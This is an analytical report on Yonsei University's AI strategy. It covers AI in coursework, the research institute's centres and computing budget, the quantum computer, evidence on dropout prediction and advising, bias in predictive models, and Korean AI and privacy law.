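For the compulsory course, Yonsei could let students use AI freely during the semester, then give them a supervised paper exam on AI-written answers. Students would have to decide whether each answer was right and explain why. This would reward the skill Yoon wants graduates to have, without requiring an AI detector. Some of the answers should be entirely correct. Otherwise students would learn only to expect a mistake every time, when outside the exam they will have to decide which answers to trust.

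## The research institute and its computers

The plan covers Yonsei's professors as well as its students. The university wants them to combine AI with their own subjects, mainly through the Institute for AI and Social Innovation, and promises them shared computers. In *Greetings*, a welcome message on the institute's website, Yoon calls the institute the largest AI research institute in Korea, without saying by what measure. Yoon also promises that the institute will provide "open data and computational resources".

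The Institute for AI and Social Innovation's *Shaping the Future of AI* lists six centres. The AI EduTech Center designs learning environments that combine AI with education. The table shows the director's department and some of the planned research subjects for each of the other five.

| Centre | Director's department | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance/Security Center | Political science and international studies | Public opinion, AI regulation, digital rights |
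| AI Technology Research Center | Industrial engineering | AI that can explain its output, bias in language models, training that protects privacy |
| AI Future Innovation Center | Business administration | AI's effects on companies, advertising and the national economy |
| AI Medical Technology Center | Pediatrics | AI models for medical data, tests of AI before hospitals adopt it |
| AI Humanity Center | Psychology | AI translation of Korean literature, digital fatigue, gaps between languages in AI models |

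Much of this research is about AI but doesn't require heavy use of it. A business professor who studies the advertising market needs surveys and company accounts, and perhaps no GPUs. No centre is devoted to physics, chemistry or biology, although scientists in those fields often use a lot of computing.

The medical and technology centres both plan to develop foundation models for medicine, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, such as reading scans. The centres could sensibly share the work, since engineers know how to train such models and doctors understand the patient records. Building separate models would take about twice the computing.

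The technology centre also plans a platform for federated learning, which lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital starts with the same model, trains it on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. A central computer averages the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. An attacker can sometimes work out details of the records from the changes, so hospitals still need other safeguards.

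### The 87 projects

The institute invited applications for its 2025 research projects on 1 September 2025, according to notices on its Korean website, and answered questions from a briefing on 17 September. It posted the notice of its opening ceremony on 13 October, so researchers were applying before it had formally opened. The 87 projects, an average of 14 or 15 per centre, may also include a second round from 2026.

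Neither 김 nor The Korea Times reports how many researchers applied, who judged the proposals or how much money each project received. The funding per project matters most for understanding what the institute does. At 50 million won each, the projects would cost 4.35 billion won, or 27% of the plan's average annual spending. At 10 million won each, they would cost less than a billion won, and each project might be able to pay for little more than a part-time assistant and some software.

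The 23 partner institutions are equally hard to assess without their names. A "cooperation network" can consist of laboratories that work together every week or of signed agreements that nobody has used yet.

Two other AI projects at Yonsei better illustrate this kind of research, though press reports don't connect either with the institute. In August 2026 OpenAI chose Yonsei for one of 14 projects on AI and society, from proposals by more than 400 individuals and organisations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the researchers will use AI to analyse the records of Korea's National Assembly and assess how well it oversees the government. Financial News' *AI to Monitor Parliamentary and Government Policy Oversight* (2026) adds that the project also covers local councils and belongs to the Yonsei Institute of State Governance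 Studies.

OpenAI is providing $1 million for the 14 projects, an average of about $71,000 each. It is also providing up to $1 million in credits for its models. The work lasts six months, and the results are due in 2027.

A model can process far more speeches than a team of political scientists could read, but someone has to decide what counts as oversight. The researchers might use it to label each question to a minister as a challenge or a friendly prompt. If it labelled polite criticism as friendly, the results would understate the oversight done by every politician who criticises politely, and adding more speeches wouldn't fix that. Yonsei plans to have several researchers verify the findings independently, which should help. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would also be worthwhile, since OpenAI both funds the work and supplies the model.

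In the other project, which is for the city of Seoul, Yonsei researchers are developing an index of the "AI gap" between residents, according to 머니투데이's *서울AI재단, 연세대와 '서울시 AI 격차 인덱스' 연구 본격화* (2026). Lee Sam-youl, a Yonsei professor, argues that the gap includes differences in people's abilities and opportunities as well as in their access to devices and AI services. The Seoul AI Foundation wants to use the work to redesign a survey of residents' digital skills that it has run since 2021.

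This could be useful even if the index is crude. A city that measured skills as well as access would learn who needed lessons, and might not stop at handing out subscriptions. The research began only in June, and neither project has reported results.

### Six data centres on one campus

김 names six sites at Sinchon for the AI data centres: the information and communications office, the AI college, the Institute for AI and Social Innovation, Engineering Hall 4, the College of Science and the medical centre. The article doesn't give the number of GPUs each site has or will get.

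A GPU cluster is a group of servers, often with eight GPUs each, linked by fast cables so that they can work on the same task. Large models need multiple GPUs because they don't fit on one. Ordinary training methods take about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, one of the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, which fits in the 141 gigabytes of a single Nvidia H200. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, almost all the memory in an eight-H200 server, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation.

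Researchers share a cluster through a queue. They log in remotely, copy their data and submit a program with a request, such as four GPUs for 12 hours. Scheduling software starts the program when enough GPUs are free. It usually gives lower priority to groups that have used the cluster heavily recently, so one laboratory can't occupy it for months. Long programs save their progress regularly so they can resume after a fault.

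If Yonsei spent the whole 130 billion won on advanced GPUs, it could buy about 890 at the government's April 2025 price. An average year of Yonsei's plan, 16.25 billion won, would buy about 111, or 14 servers. *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025), a joint plan by several ministries, budgeted 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, or 146 million won each, including servers and a system to manage them. Yonsei might pay more or less today, especially as it would be buying far fewer.

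If 111 GPUs were busy 70% of the time, they would provide about 680,000 GPU-hours a year. An equal split among the institute's 87 projects would give each about 7,800 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server nonstop for about 41 days. A project on translating novels would probably never need that much, while one that trains a medical foundation model from scratch could use it up quickly. Yonsei would therefore do better to let projects compete for time than to divide it equally.

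Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 system draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so 14 of them would draw up to about 200 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If cooling and other equipment added 40%, and electricity cost 170 won per kilowatt-hour, running the cluster at full power for a year would cost about 420 million won. Many older server rooms supply less than 10 kilowatts to a whole cabinet of machines, so Yonsei may have to rebuild some rooms before it can install the servers.

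A cluster also needs staff to replace broken parts, update the software, control access to data and help users, including professors in fields such as literature, when their programs crash. Five engineers at 100 million won a year each would cost more than the electricity. Together, the engineers and electricity would cost about 0.9 billion won a year. Yonsei could afford that, but Korean companies want the same engineers and can often pay them more.

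Spreading the equipment over six sites makes it harder to run. Fourteen servers would mean two or three per site, and each site would need its own cooling and repairs. Training one model across several buildings would also be slow, because the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Counting both directions, the links inside an H200 server can move 900 gigabytes a second for each GPU, while a 100-gigabit connection between buildings can move 25.

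The medical centre has a good reason to have its own machines, since its patient records are sensitive and it may not want them to leave its network. There is less reason to spread the other computers across five more sites. Perhaps the colleges already own computers there and Yonsei intends to join them into one system. A shared login and a single queue would then be an improvement even without new GPUs, because one department could use machines that another leaves idle at night.

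The Asia Business Daily's *Establishing Research Centers and Opening Cloud Services... Universities Are 'Studying AI Intensively'* reports that Korea University in Seoul launched something similar, a GPU cloud service, in February 2025. The service lets researchers use GPUs over a network without owning any.

### Free GPUs from the state

Yonsei may not need to buy most of its computing. In December 2025 the Science Ministry began inviting proposals to use 4,336 advanced GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Universities and research institutes pay nothing, and companies pay 5% to 10% of the market price. At the 2025 price, these GPUs would have cost about 630 billion won to buy, nearly five times the budget of Yonsei's whole plan. In 2026 the ministry published *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서*, a guide to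 a rolling call for applications from universities, companies and institutes.

Government ministries have a separate share of the state's GPUs for national projects. *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, reports that 52 projects will share 2,832 GPUs, or about 54 each. Yonsei could buy about as many GPUs with a year's funding as two average projects would have. The ministry inspects usage every month and takes GPUs back from projects that fall behind their plans.

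That rule keeps expensive machines busy, but it suits researchers who already know what they want to run. A historian testing whether AI can read damaged documents may work for a week, wait two months for better scans and then start again. Yonsei's own cluster would be most useful for early work like this and for medical data. Teams that needed hundreds of GPUs could test their methods on campus and then apply to the state.

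The supply of shared GPUs should grow. In August 2026 the government and its private partners broke ground on a National AI Computing Center in Haenam, in the far south-west, which will have 15,000 advanced AI chips, ZDNet Korea reports. Yonsei's 130 billion won would buy about 6% as many. GPU servers also age quickly. If Yonsei replaced them after five years, a cluster bought in 2027 would last until 2032, just after the university's graduate school grant probably ends.

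### The quantum computer in Incheon

Yonsei also wants to support its research with "quantum-AI hybrid" infrastructure. It already has a quantum computer, a 127-qubit IBM Quantum System One. IBM and the university unveiled it in November 2024 as the first of its kind in Korea. The machine is on the International Campus in Incheon, about 30 kilometres from the six data centres. In the university's May anniversary address, Yoon promised to build a quantum computing hub on that campus.

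A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. It gives 0 or 1 when measured, but before that it can be in a combination of the two, which sets the probability of each result. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits. In many hybrid methods, an ordinary computer chooses the settings of those operations, the quantum computer runs the circuit, and the ordinary computer uses the results to choose better settings.

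The smallest example has one qubit, which starts at 0, and one setting, the angle by which the circuit rotates it. The score is the average of many measurements, with each 0 counting as +1 and each 1 as −1. In theory it equals the cosine of the angle. The aim is to make the score as low as possible.

Suppose the ordinary computer starts at 57 degrees, where the score is about 0.54. To find which way to move the angle, it requests two more scores, one at an angle 90 degrees larger (about −0.84) and one at an angle 90 degrees smaller (about +0.84). Half the difference, −0.84, is the slope, so a larger angle will lower the score. The computer moves the angle by 0.84 radians, or 48 degrees, and repeats these steps.

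| Round | Angle (degrees) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 57 | 0.54 |
| After 1 | 105 | −0.26 |
| After 2 | 160 | −0.94 |
| After 3 | 180 | −1.00 |

In chemistry, the score could be the energy of a molecule, and the lowest score would correspond to the molecule's most stable state. In machine learning, it could be the number of mistakes a model makes when it sorts images. The loop stays the same, but the circuit has many qubits and perhaps a hundred settings. Each round then requires 200 scores, or 200,000 runs of the circuit at 1,000 measurements per score. A signal covers the distance to Sinchon in well under a millisecond, much less time than the wait for a turn on the machine.

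An ordinary computer can easily do the one-qubit example by itself. Quantum computers might have an advantage with many qubits, because fully describing 127 qubits takes 2¹²⁷ numbers, far more than any computer can store. But large circuits often have a "barren plateau", where almost every change of settings leaves the score nearly the same. With 40 qubits, a typical slope could be about one in a million. Detecting it would take about a trillion runs, or more than 30 years at 1,000 runs a second.

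Researchers can design circuits that avoid these plateaus, but this may remove the reason for using a quantum computer. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo et al., 2025) examines common designs that provably avoid them and argues that ordinary computers can simulate many of these circuits, sometimes with initial data from a quantum machine. The paper doesn't prove this for every possible circuit, so a useful exception may still exist.

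Tests of quantum machine learning have been discouraging too. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) compared 12 popular quantum models with ordinary ones on 160 datasets, and the ordinary models generally did better. The quantum models often did just as well without entanglement, a link between qubits that is hard to imitate on ordinary computers. The tests used small simulated circuits, so they don't rule out an advantage on larger machines.

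IBM and the bank HSBC reported a more favourable result in September 2025. They used a quantum computer to transform data on bond trading, and predictions of whether a trade would go through improved by up to 34%. But a simulation of the same circuit without hardware errors didn't produce the gain. It is strange for a method to work better because of a machine's errors, and other researchers would need to find out why before a bank relied on the method.

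By the end of 2025, hybrid loops had not clearly beaten the best ordinary methods on a useful problem. Yonsei still has good reasons to study them, and students can learn a great deal from using a real machine. AI can also help quantum computers, for example by detecting their errors, and this may be the more productive way to combine the two. But the quantum computer probably won't speed up many of the institute's 87 projects, and Yonsei shouldn't treat it as a substitute for GPUs.

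### What AI does to research

Better computers and more AI will probably help Yonsei's professors publish more papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

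AI did not necessarily cause all of this. Scientists with more money, more assistants and better data are probably more likely to take up AI, and they would publish more anyway. Yonsei could easily overestimate the institute's effect in the same way, because the researchers who won its 87 projects were presumably strong already. It would learn more by comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed selection.

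The study also found a drawback for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues mapped papers mathematically so that similar subjects lay close together, and papers that used AI covered 4.6% less ground than others. Researchers who followed up the same piece of AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists crowd into those areas and neglect questions that are harder to measure.

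A fall of 4.6% is small, and some concentration may be good if it means that scientists are working on problems they can solve. But the effect could be larger in a programme that selects projects because they use AI. Medical researchers have millions of scans and laboratory results, while a scholar of an obscure Korean poet may have a few hundred pages, some of them handwritten. The study didn't cover the humanities, but the scholar would probably find it harder to write a convincing AI proposal.

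Language models affect research differently from the specialised tools that make up most of that record. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They estimated from the text when each author started writing with a language model, then compared that author's output with that of similar researchers. Authors who adopted the models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on sites for biology and the social sciences.

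Researchers at Asian institutions gained more, between 43% and 89% depending on the site, probably because many of them had been losing time to writing in English. Yonsei can expect some of this benefit without buying any GPUs. The benefit is also fair, since a good Korean chemist shouldn't also have to write good English. But if Yonsei's output rises by half, the university won't be able to tell from the number of papers whether its professors are discovering more or just writing faster.

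Polished writing has also become a less reliable sign of quality. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published when their language was more complex, while papers written with AI were less likely to be. Yonsei's committees will have more proposals and papers to read, and will have to read them more closely.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that people who searched with AI came across a wider range of earlier work, including more books and recent papers. This is consistent with the narrowing Hao and colleagues observed, because a scientist can read widely and still choose a topic with convenient data. Both studies describe researchers who mostly used AI as a tool. Newer systems that carry out long research tasks themselves could change the results in either direction, though Yonsei's rule against using AI to generate hypotheses would limit what its researchers can try.

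National funding will also make AI-friendly topics more attractive. The Science Ministry's basic research programme lets scientists propose their own subjects, and for 2027 it has a new category for projects that use AI on hard scientific problems, according to 전자신문's *개인기초연구에도 AI 활용해 과학 난제 푼다* (2026). A Yonsei professor who adds AI to a proposal may therefore be more likely to get money from both the state and the university.

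The institute could counter this fairly cheaply by paying researchers to create data where little exists. Scanning and transcribing a few thousand pages of old Korean letters would require patient people more than GPUs. The work might not produce a paper for two or three years, but historians could then use the letters to investigate questions that no AI model can answer now.

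## AI and data in running the university

The administrative part of Yonsei's plan builds on institutional research (IR), the use of a university's own data to guide its management. An IR office might work out which first-year courses students fail most often, or whether students with scholarships graduate sooner. 세계일보's *선문대 주축 천안·아산 6개 대학, AI·데이터 기반 대학혁신 손잡았다* reports that six universities in and around Cheonan and Asan, in South Chungcheong Province, formed an association to share the problems they have with IR. Among other things, they discussed getting departments to share their data.

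Yonsei says it has linked at least five systems it developed itself. 김 names them but says little about what they do, so the questions in the table are only examples of what such systems can help answer.

| System | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Personalised support for student growth | Which students may need to see an adviser? |
| Analysis of research results and trends | In which fields are Yonsei's papers gaining citations? |
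| Long-term planning and allocation of resources | Which programmes have spent their budgets and met their targets? |
| Analysis of university evaluations | Why did Yonsei's score in a ranking fall? |
| Knowledge hub | How did another office solve this problem last year? |

A data pipeline regularly copies records from separate databases, converts them to a common format and matches those that belong to the same person or department. One office may have a student's name in Korean and another may have the passport spelling, but the student number links the two records. Records are harder to reconcile when offices define the same term differently. The finance office may count students as enrolled once they have paid, while the academic office counts everyone who hasn't withdrawn. Staff presumably look up the combined data in the Yonsei Data Portal.

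The planning system is the best documented. It opened in August 2025, and its user manual shows departments how to enter their budgets, programmes and performance targets. Sixty-four departments entered their results in spring 2026. The knowledge hub is probably much newer, because Yonsei added an "administrative hub" for sharing knowledge to its development plan only in June. By the end of the 2025 academic year, the university had finished 18.8% of the steps in its IR project and begun another 62.5%. It had also changed the schedule for two chatbots, one for research support and one for academic questions.

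### From records to a decision

Yonsei wants the system to forecast results and simulate choices by 2029, as well as report what has happened. The university hasn't said what the system will forecast. Student dropout is a likely subject, since the June review added a target for the share of at-risk students the university detects.

To predict which students will drop out, staff first collect former students' records and note who did. A program then looks for patterns in the students' grades, course registrations and periods of leave. Staff test the resulting model on a later group of students whose records the program hasn't used, because a model can fit old data well and still fail on new cases. If it passes, it can estimate each current student's chance of dropping out.

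Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Performance Comparison of Machine Learning based Prediction Models for University Students Dropout*, built four models to predict dropout, ranging from a simple decision tree to deep learning. The choice of model depends partly on who will use it. *Student Dropout Prediction for University with High Precision and Recall* explains that counselling services mainly need accurate predictions, whereas academic offices need to know why students leave. An adviser who knows only that a student has an 18% risk of dropping out has little to discuss with that student.

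Suppose that 500 of 10,000 students will drop out, and that a model flags 80% of them (400) along with 10% of the other 9,500 (950). Only about 30% of the 1,350 flagged students will drop out, but that is still about six times the 5% expected from choosing students at random.

The university can also set a stricter threshold that flags only students at higher risk. Suppose the model then flags half of the students who would leave and 2% of those who would stay. The table compares the two choices, assuming that each flagged student gets two hours of advising and that advising retains one in ten of the flagged students who would otherwise leave.

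| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 1,350 | 440 |
| Real cases among them | 400 (30%) | 250 (57%) |
| Real cases missed | 100 | 250 |
| Hours of advising | 2,700 | 880 |
| Students who stay because of it | 40 | 25 |

In this very simple simulation, the looser threshold keeps 15 more students but takes 1,820 more hours of advisers' time, or about 121 hours for each additional student. A person then has to decide whether that is the best use of the advisers' time, and an adviser has to decide what each student needs.

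The last row assumes that advising works one time in ten. If it works one time in fifty, the looser threshold keeps only eight students. Yonsei would have to find the real rate by experiment, because even an accurate dropout model predicts only who will leave, not who would stay if somebody called.

The 5% dropout rate is realistic for Korea. Jeong and Kim report that 4.9% of students at four-year universities, or 97,326, dropped out in 2021. Yonsei's rate is probably lower, which would make a larger share of flags false alarms. With 200 dropouts instead of 500 and the same error rates, only 14% of flagged students would actually drop out. Some students also leave leading universities to retake the entrance exam and apply to medical school, and an adviser may have no good reason to stop them.

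False alarms matter less here than in cheating detection, because an unnecessary offer of help does less harm than a false accusation. But they take up advisers' time, and students may lose confidence if they learn that a computer has flagged them as likely to fail. Yonsei's new detection target could lead to more false alarms. If the university judges the system only by the share of at-risk students it finds, flagging every student would be the easiest way to reach 100%.

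Other Korean universities are building similar systems. Kangwon National University wants to use students' academic records and data on campus life to prevent dropout by March 2028, according to 프레시안's *강원대 ‘AI Native 대학’ 전환 가속화…‘KNU 통합 AI 포털시스템’ 구축 착수*. The president of Incheon National University demonstrated an AI service in its IR system. 김's *인천대, ‘AI Native University, AI For Good’ 선언* reports that the university said its members would still interpret the context, correct errors and make strategic decisions. Yonsei has said that its system will support decisions, but it has not said who will make them or whether those people can overrule the system.

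### Does prediction help students?

Georgia State University in Atlanta is the best-known example of a university using predictions to guide student advising. Since 2012 it has checked students' records daily for about 800 warning signs, such as a weak grade in a course that matters for later ones, and advisers contact the students who show them. The university's six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to about 54% in the mid-2010s.

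Prediction can't explain the whole rise, because much of it came before 2012. Georgia State also hired about 40 more advisers and gave small grants to students who were about to lose their places over unpaid bills. A university that bought the software without hiring advisers would copy the cheaper and perhaps less useful part of the programme.

A randomised trial tested a similar approach on more than 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at Georgia State and ten other American universities. Some students received intensive advising guided by data, and the rest received their university's normal support. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2021), by the research organisation Ithaka S+R, found no significant overall benefit after four years, although students at Georgia State did benefit. Georgia State had years of practice and led the project, so Yonsei should probably expect results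 closer to those of the other ten, at least at first.

A trial at a Dutch university tested the value of the predictions more directly. Plak and colleagues (2022), in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, randomly varied whether counsellors received information on their first-year students' risk. The system identified students at risk, but giving counsellors the information neither reduced dropout nor increased the credits students earned. The counsellors may have already known who was struggling, or had no new help to offer.

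Personal coaching has a better record. *The Effects of Student Coaching* (Bettinger and Baker, 2014) covers more than 13,000 students, many of them older than typical undergraduates. Colleges used lotteries to decide which students got a coach. The coaches called regularly to talk about goals, time management and problems outside class. Students with coaches were about five percentage points more likely to be enrolled a year later. At some colleges, coaches used predictions to decide whom to call and when, but the trial compared coaching with no coaching, so it can't show what the predictions added.

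Chatbots can help with narrower tasks. In *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College*, Page and Gehlbach (2017) tested a chatbot that reminded Georgia State's incoming students about forms and deadlines and answered their questions. The chatbot raised enrolment by 3.3 percentage points among students who had committed to the university. This is encouraging for Yonsei's academic chatbot, although few students admitted to Yonsei lose their places over missed paperwork.

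Schools in Wisconsin have used dropout predictions for about a decade. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) found that the predictions ranked students' risk accurately. But it found no good evidence that labeling students high-risk helped anyone graduate, based on a comparison of otherwise very similar students just above and below the cutoff for the label. Schools could have directed help almost as well by looking at which schools and districts had the most dropouts. For Yonsei, the equivalent might be to improve a first-year course that hundreds of students fail, which it could identify with a spreadsheet, without a forecast for each student.

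Together, these studies suggest that Yonsei should spend more on advisers than on better predictions. The evidence comes mostly from the United States, where more students drop out, often for lack of money, so Yonsei would need its own trial. It could offer extra advising to a random half of the flagged students and compare how many in each half are still enrolled a year later.

### Unequal errors

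A model can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara and colleagues, 2024) used American national data to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree. The table shows how often the models were wrong.

| Group | Graduates whom the models expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the models expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% |
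| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The effect of these errors depends on how a university uses the prediction. If it rejects applicants who are predicted to fail, it will turn away more Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. If it offers them extra help instead, it will miss more of the white and Asian students who need it.

But the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2024) found that their models for Virginia community colleges would direct too little support to Black students near the threshold. One cause was that the colleges' records predicted success less well for Black students, especially new ones, and removing race from the data wouldn't fix that.

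The main concern at Yonsei may be its roughly 10,000 international students. Their earlier schooling varies widely, and a model may have data on only a handful of past students from some countries. It could also flag men just back from military service as at risk because of their long absence. Yonsei should publish error rates for such groups before advisers start using the system.

### When forecasts move money

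Yonsei also wants its forecasts to guide how it allocates resources. The development plan's budget for 2026 is about 117 billion won, roughly seven times the AI plan's annual average, so the system could have a large effect even if it shifted only a few per cent of that money.

A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a literature department's applications fall by chance from 100 to 90, and a forecasting system predicts 80 next year. The university responds by not filling a vacant professor's post. The department then offers fewer courses, fewer students apply, and the forecast looks accurate. Nobody will know whether applications would have recovered if the university had filled the post.

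Departments also have a reason to raise whatever figures bring them money. Washington State began paying its community colleges for measured student progress in 2007. Short-term certificates counted toward the payments and were quicker to produce than two-year degrees. Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015), in *Evaluating the Impacts of "New" Performance Funding in Higher Education*, found that the colleges then awarded more of these certificates but made little progress on degrees.

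Yonsei's own review shows how difficult such figures are to interpret. The university met 136 of 157 targets (86.6%) in 2024, but only 145 of 191 (75.9%) in 2025. The average result in 2025 was still 113% of the target, because large successes on some measures offset failures on others. A task to improve administrative skills reached 254% of its target, more likely because the target was too low than because staff did extraordinarily well. Departments can request changes to their targets and budgets, and if money depends on the results, they will have good reason to ask for easier targets.

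Research could suffer most if a mechanical formula moved money away from projects that spend slowly. Yonsei spent only 24.8% of its 2025 budget for ambitious interdisciplinary research, and the task reached 77.8% of its targets on average. The planners say such research needs time to produce results. The formula would therefore cut the kind of work that the Institute for AI and Social Innovation is supposed to encourage.

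The planners wrote in June that their evaluation relied mainly on numbers and couldn't adequately reflect quality, and they intend to add written self-assessments by departments. They also want evaluation results to influence the next year's budgets. These aims conflict to some extent, because a department is unlikely to write frankly about its failures if it expects to lose money for them.

A simulation could also tempt Yonsei to put its rankings ahead of teaching. The same team is responsible for Yonsei's long-term plan and its participation in the QS, Times Higher Education and JoongAng Ilbo rankings, according to Yonsei University's *Office of University Planning and Management*. This is efficient because both tasks use the same data. But the team could find from a simulation that hiring a few highly cited scientists would raise Yonsei's rank more than improving first-year teaching, which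 rankings measure poorly. Kyung Hee University's system already compares the university's figures with those of its rivals, 서울신문 reports.

Yonsei could reduce these risks by using forecasts to start a discussion with a department rather than to set its budget. It could also limit how much a forecast can change any budget in a year. Yonsei would then reward success more slowly, but it could reverse mistakes much more easily.

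### What Korean law requires

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest rules for particular uses apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes student assessment in early childhood, primary and secondary education among the high-impact areas, but not student assessment at universities.

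Other parts of the list could still apply to Yonsei. One covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions. A model that suggests whom an adviser should call probably isn't covered, but one that decides who keeps a scholarship might be. AI that evaluates employees could also be covered. The list also includes health care, which matters for Yonsei's hospitals, and the government can add areas by decree. A separate category for decisions by public institutions probably doesn't cover Yonsei, which is private.

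Even then, the duties may fall on someone other than the university. The Act applies to businesses that develop and provide AI and to those that offer products or services containing it, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). A university that runs a prediction model only for its own staff doesn't clearly do either. If it offers students a chatbot, it is more likely to count as a provider and might have to tell them that they are using AI.

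The government's detailed rules make it less likely that the Act protects students. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the Science Ministry shifted protection from the people affected by AI to its "users", who can include organisations that buy a system and apply it to others. If Yonsei bought a model to predict which students will drop out, the Act might therefore protect the university from the supplier rather than protect the students. Yonsei says it developed its current platforms itself, so it may not have even that protection. A presidential council has called for amendments to fix such problems.

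The European Union takes a broader approach, with high-risk areas that include education and vocational training in general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows. However, the EU has postponed the main duties for AI systems in these areas to December 2027.

Korea's privacy law is more relevant to Yonsei. Article 37-2, in force since 15 March 2024, covers decisions that fully automated systems make by processing personal information. People can ask for an explanation of such a decision. If it significantly affects their rights or duties, they can also refuse it, and the organisation must then normally stop applying it or have a person reconsider it. Organisations must also disclose their criteria and procedures for these decisions. Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* gives the text of the article.

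However, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, people can't refuse a decision if they were clearly informed of it in advance in a consent form or contract, or if a statute clearly provides for it. They can still ask for an explanation or review. A university could therefore weaken its students' right to refuse by adding a paragraph to the forms they sign at enrolment.

These rules apply to universities only when no person takes part in the decision. If software cancelled a student's scholarship by itself, Article 37-2 would cover it. If an official read the software's recommendation, looked at the student's circumstances and then cancelled the scholarship, it probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether the article would cover an official who approves 300 recommendations in ten minutes. If Yonsei uses AI only to "support" decisions, as it promises, most uses would fall outside the article,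 and students would have fewer rights even when a forecast had influenced the result.

Yonsei University's *Privacy Policy*, in force since August 2026, has no section on automated decisions, so Yonsei probably doesn't make any at present. The policy commits the university to using personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, and to taking steps such as asking for separate consent if that purpose changes. Predicting dropout from grades could reasonably count as managing academic records. It would be harder to justify using the family and household information that Yonsei holds for tuition and scholarships, or the questions students type into an AI platform. Yonsei keeps many of these records "semi-permanently", so a dropout model could use data about people who left decades ago and never expected this use.

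Yonsei could do more than the law requires with few drawbacks. It could tell students when it flags them and why, let them correct mistakes, and let them opt out of the predictions. Some students who needed help would probably opt out, but an adviser's call is unlikely to help a student who resents it.

### Administrative jobs

Yonsei says the 2029 system will reduce repetitive administrative work. Neither 김 nor The Korea Times reports which tasks it will take over, how many hours it will save or what will happen to the people who do them now. The conference after the ceremony was about the future of work, but Yonsei has not announced job cuts or promised to avoid them.

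The data pipeline is more likely to save clerical time than the forecasts and simulations, which won't save much by themselves. With it, staff who now enter the same student numbers for a ministry report, two rankings and an internal review could enter them once. Chatbots could answer common questions about deadlines and certificates. The new system will also create work, since someone has to correct the data, test the models and explain their results to departments.

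Kwangwoon University in Seoul has been more specific, with plans to automate receipts, purchasing, payroll, and data entry and checking, according to *광운대, ‘행정 AX 미래전략위원회’ 출범…AI 기반 행정 혁신 추진* (지, 2026). Staff will have more time for international work, cooperation with companies, property development and responses to government policy. The university has set up a committee to lead the changes and a task force that will start with payroll and purchasing. This isn't a promise to keep every job either, but employees can at least see which tasks will change first.

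If 100 office workers each saved four hours of a 40-hour week, Yonsei would gain the working time of ten people. It could save money without dismissing anyone by leaving ten posts empty as people retired. It could instead train ten people as student advisers, which the evidence from Georgia State and the coaching trial would support. Not every payroll clerk would want that job or be good at it, so Yonsei would need to start training people well before 2029.

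Yonsei is also planning a new personnel portal with an improved system for evaluating staff. The university hasn't said that the portal will use AI or connect to the 2029 system. If the portal does both, employees will want to know whether the software that takes over part of their work will also help evaluate their remaining work.
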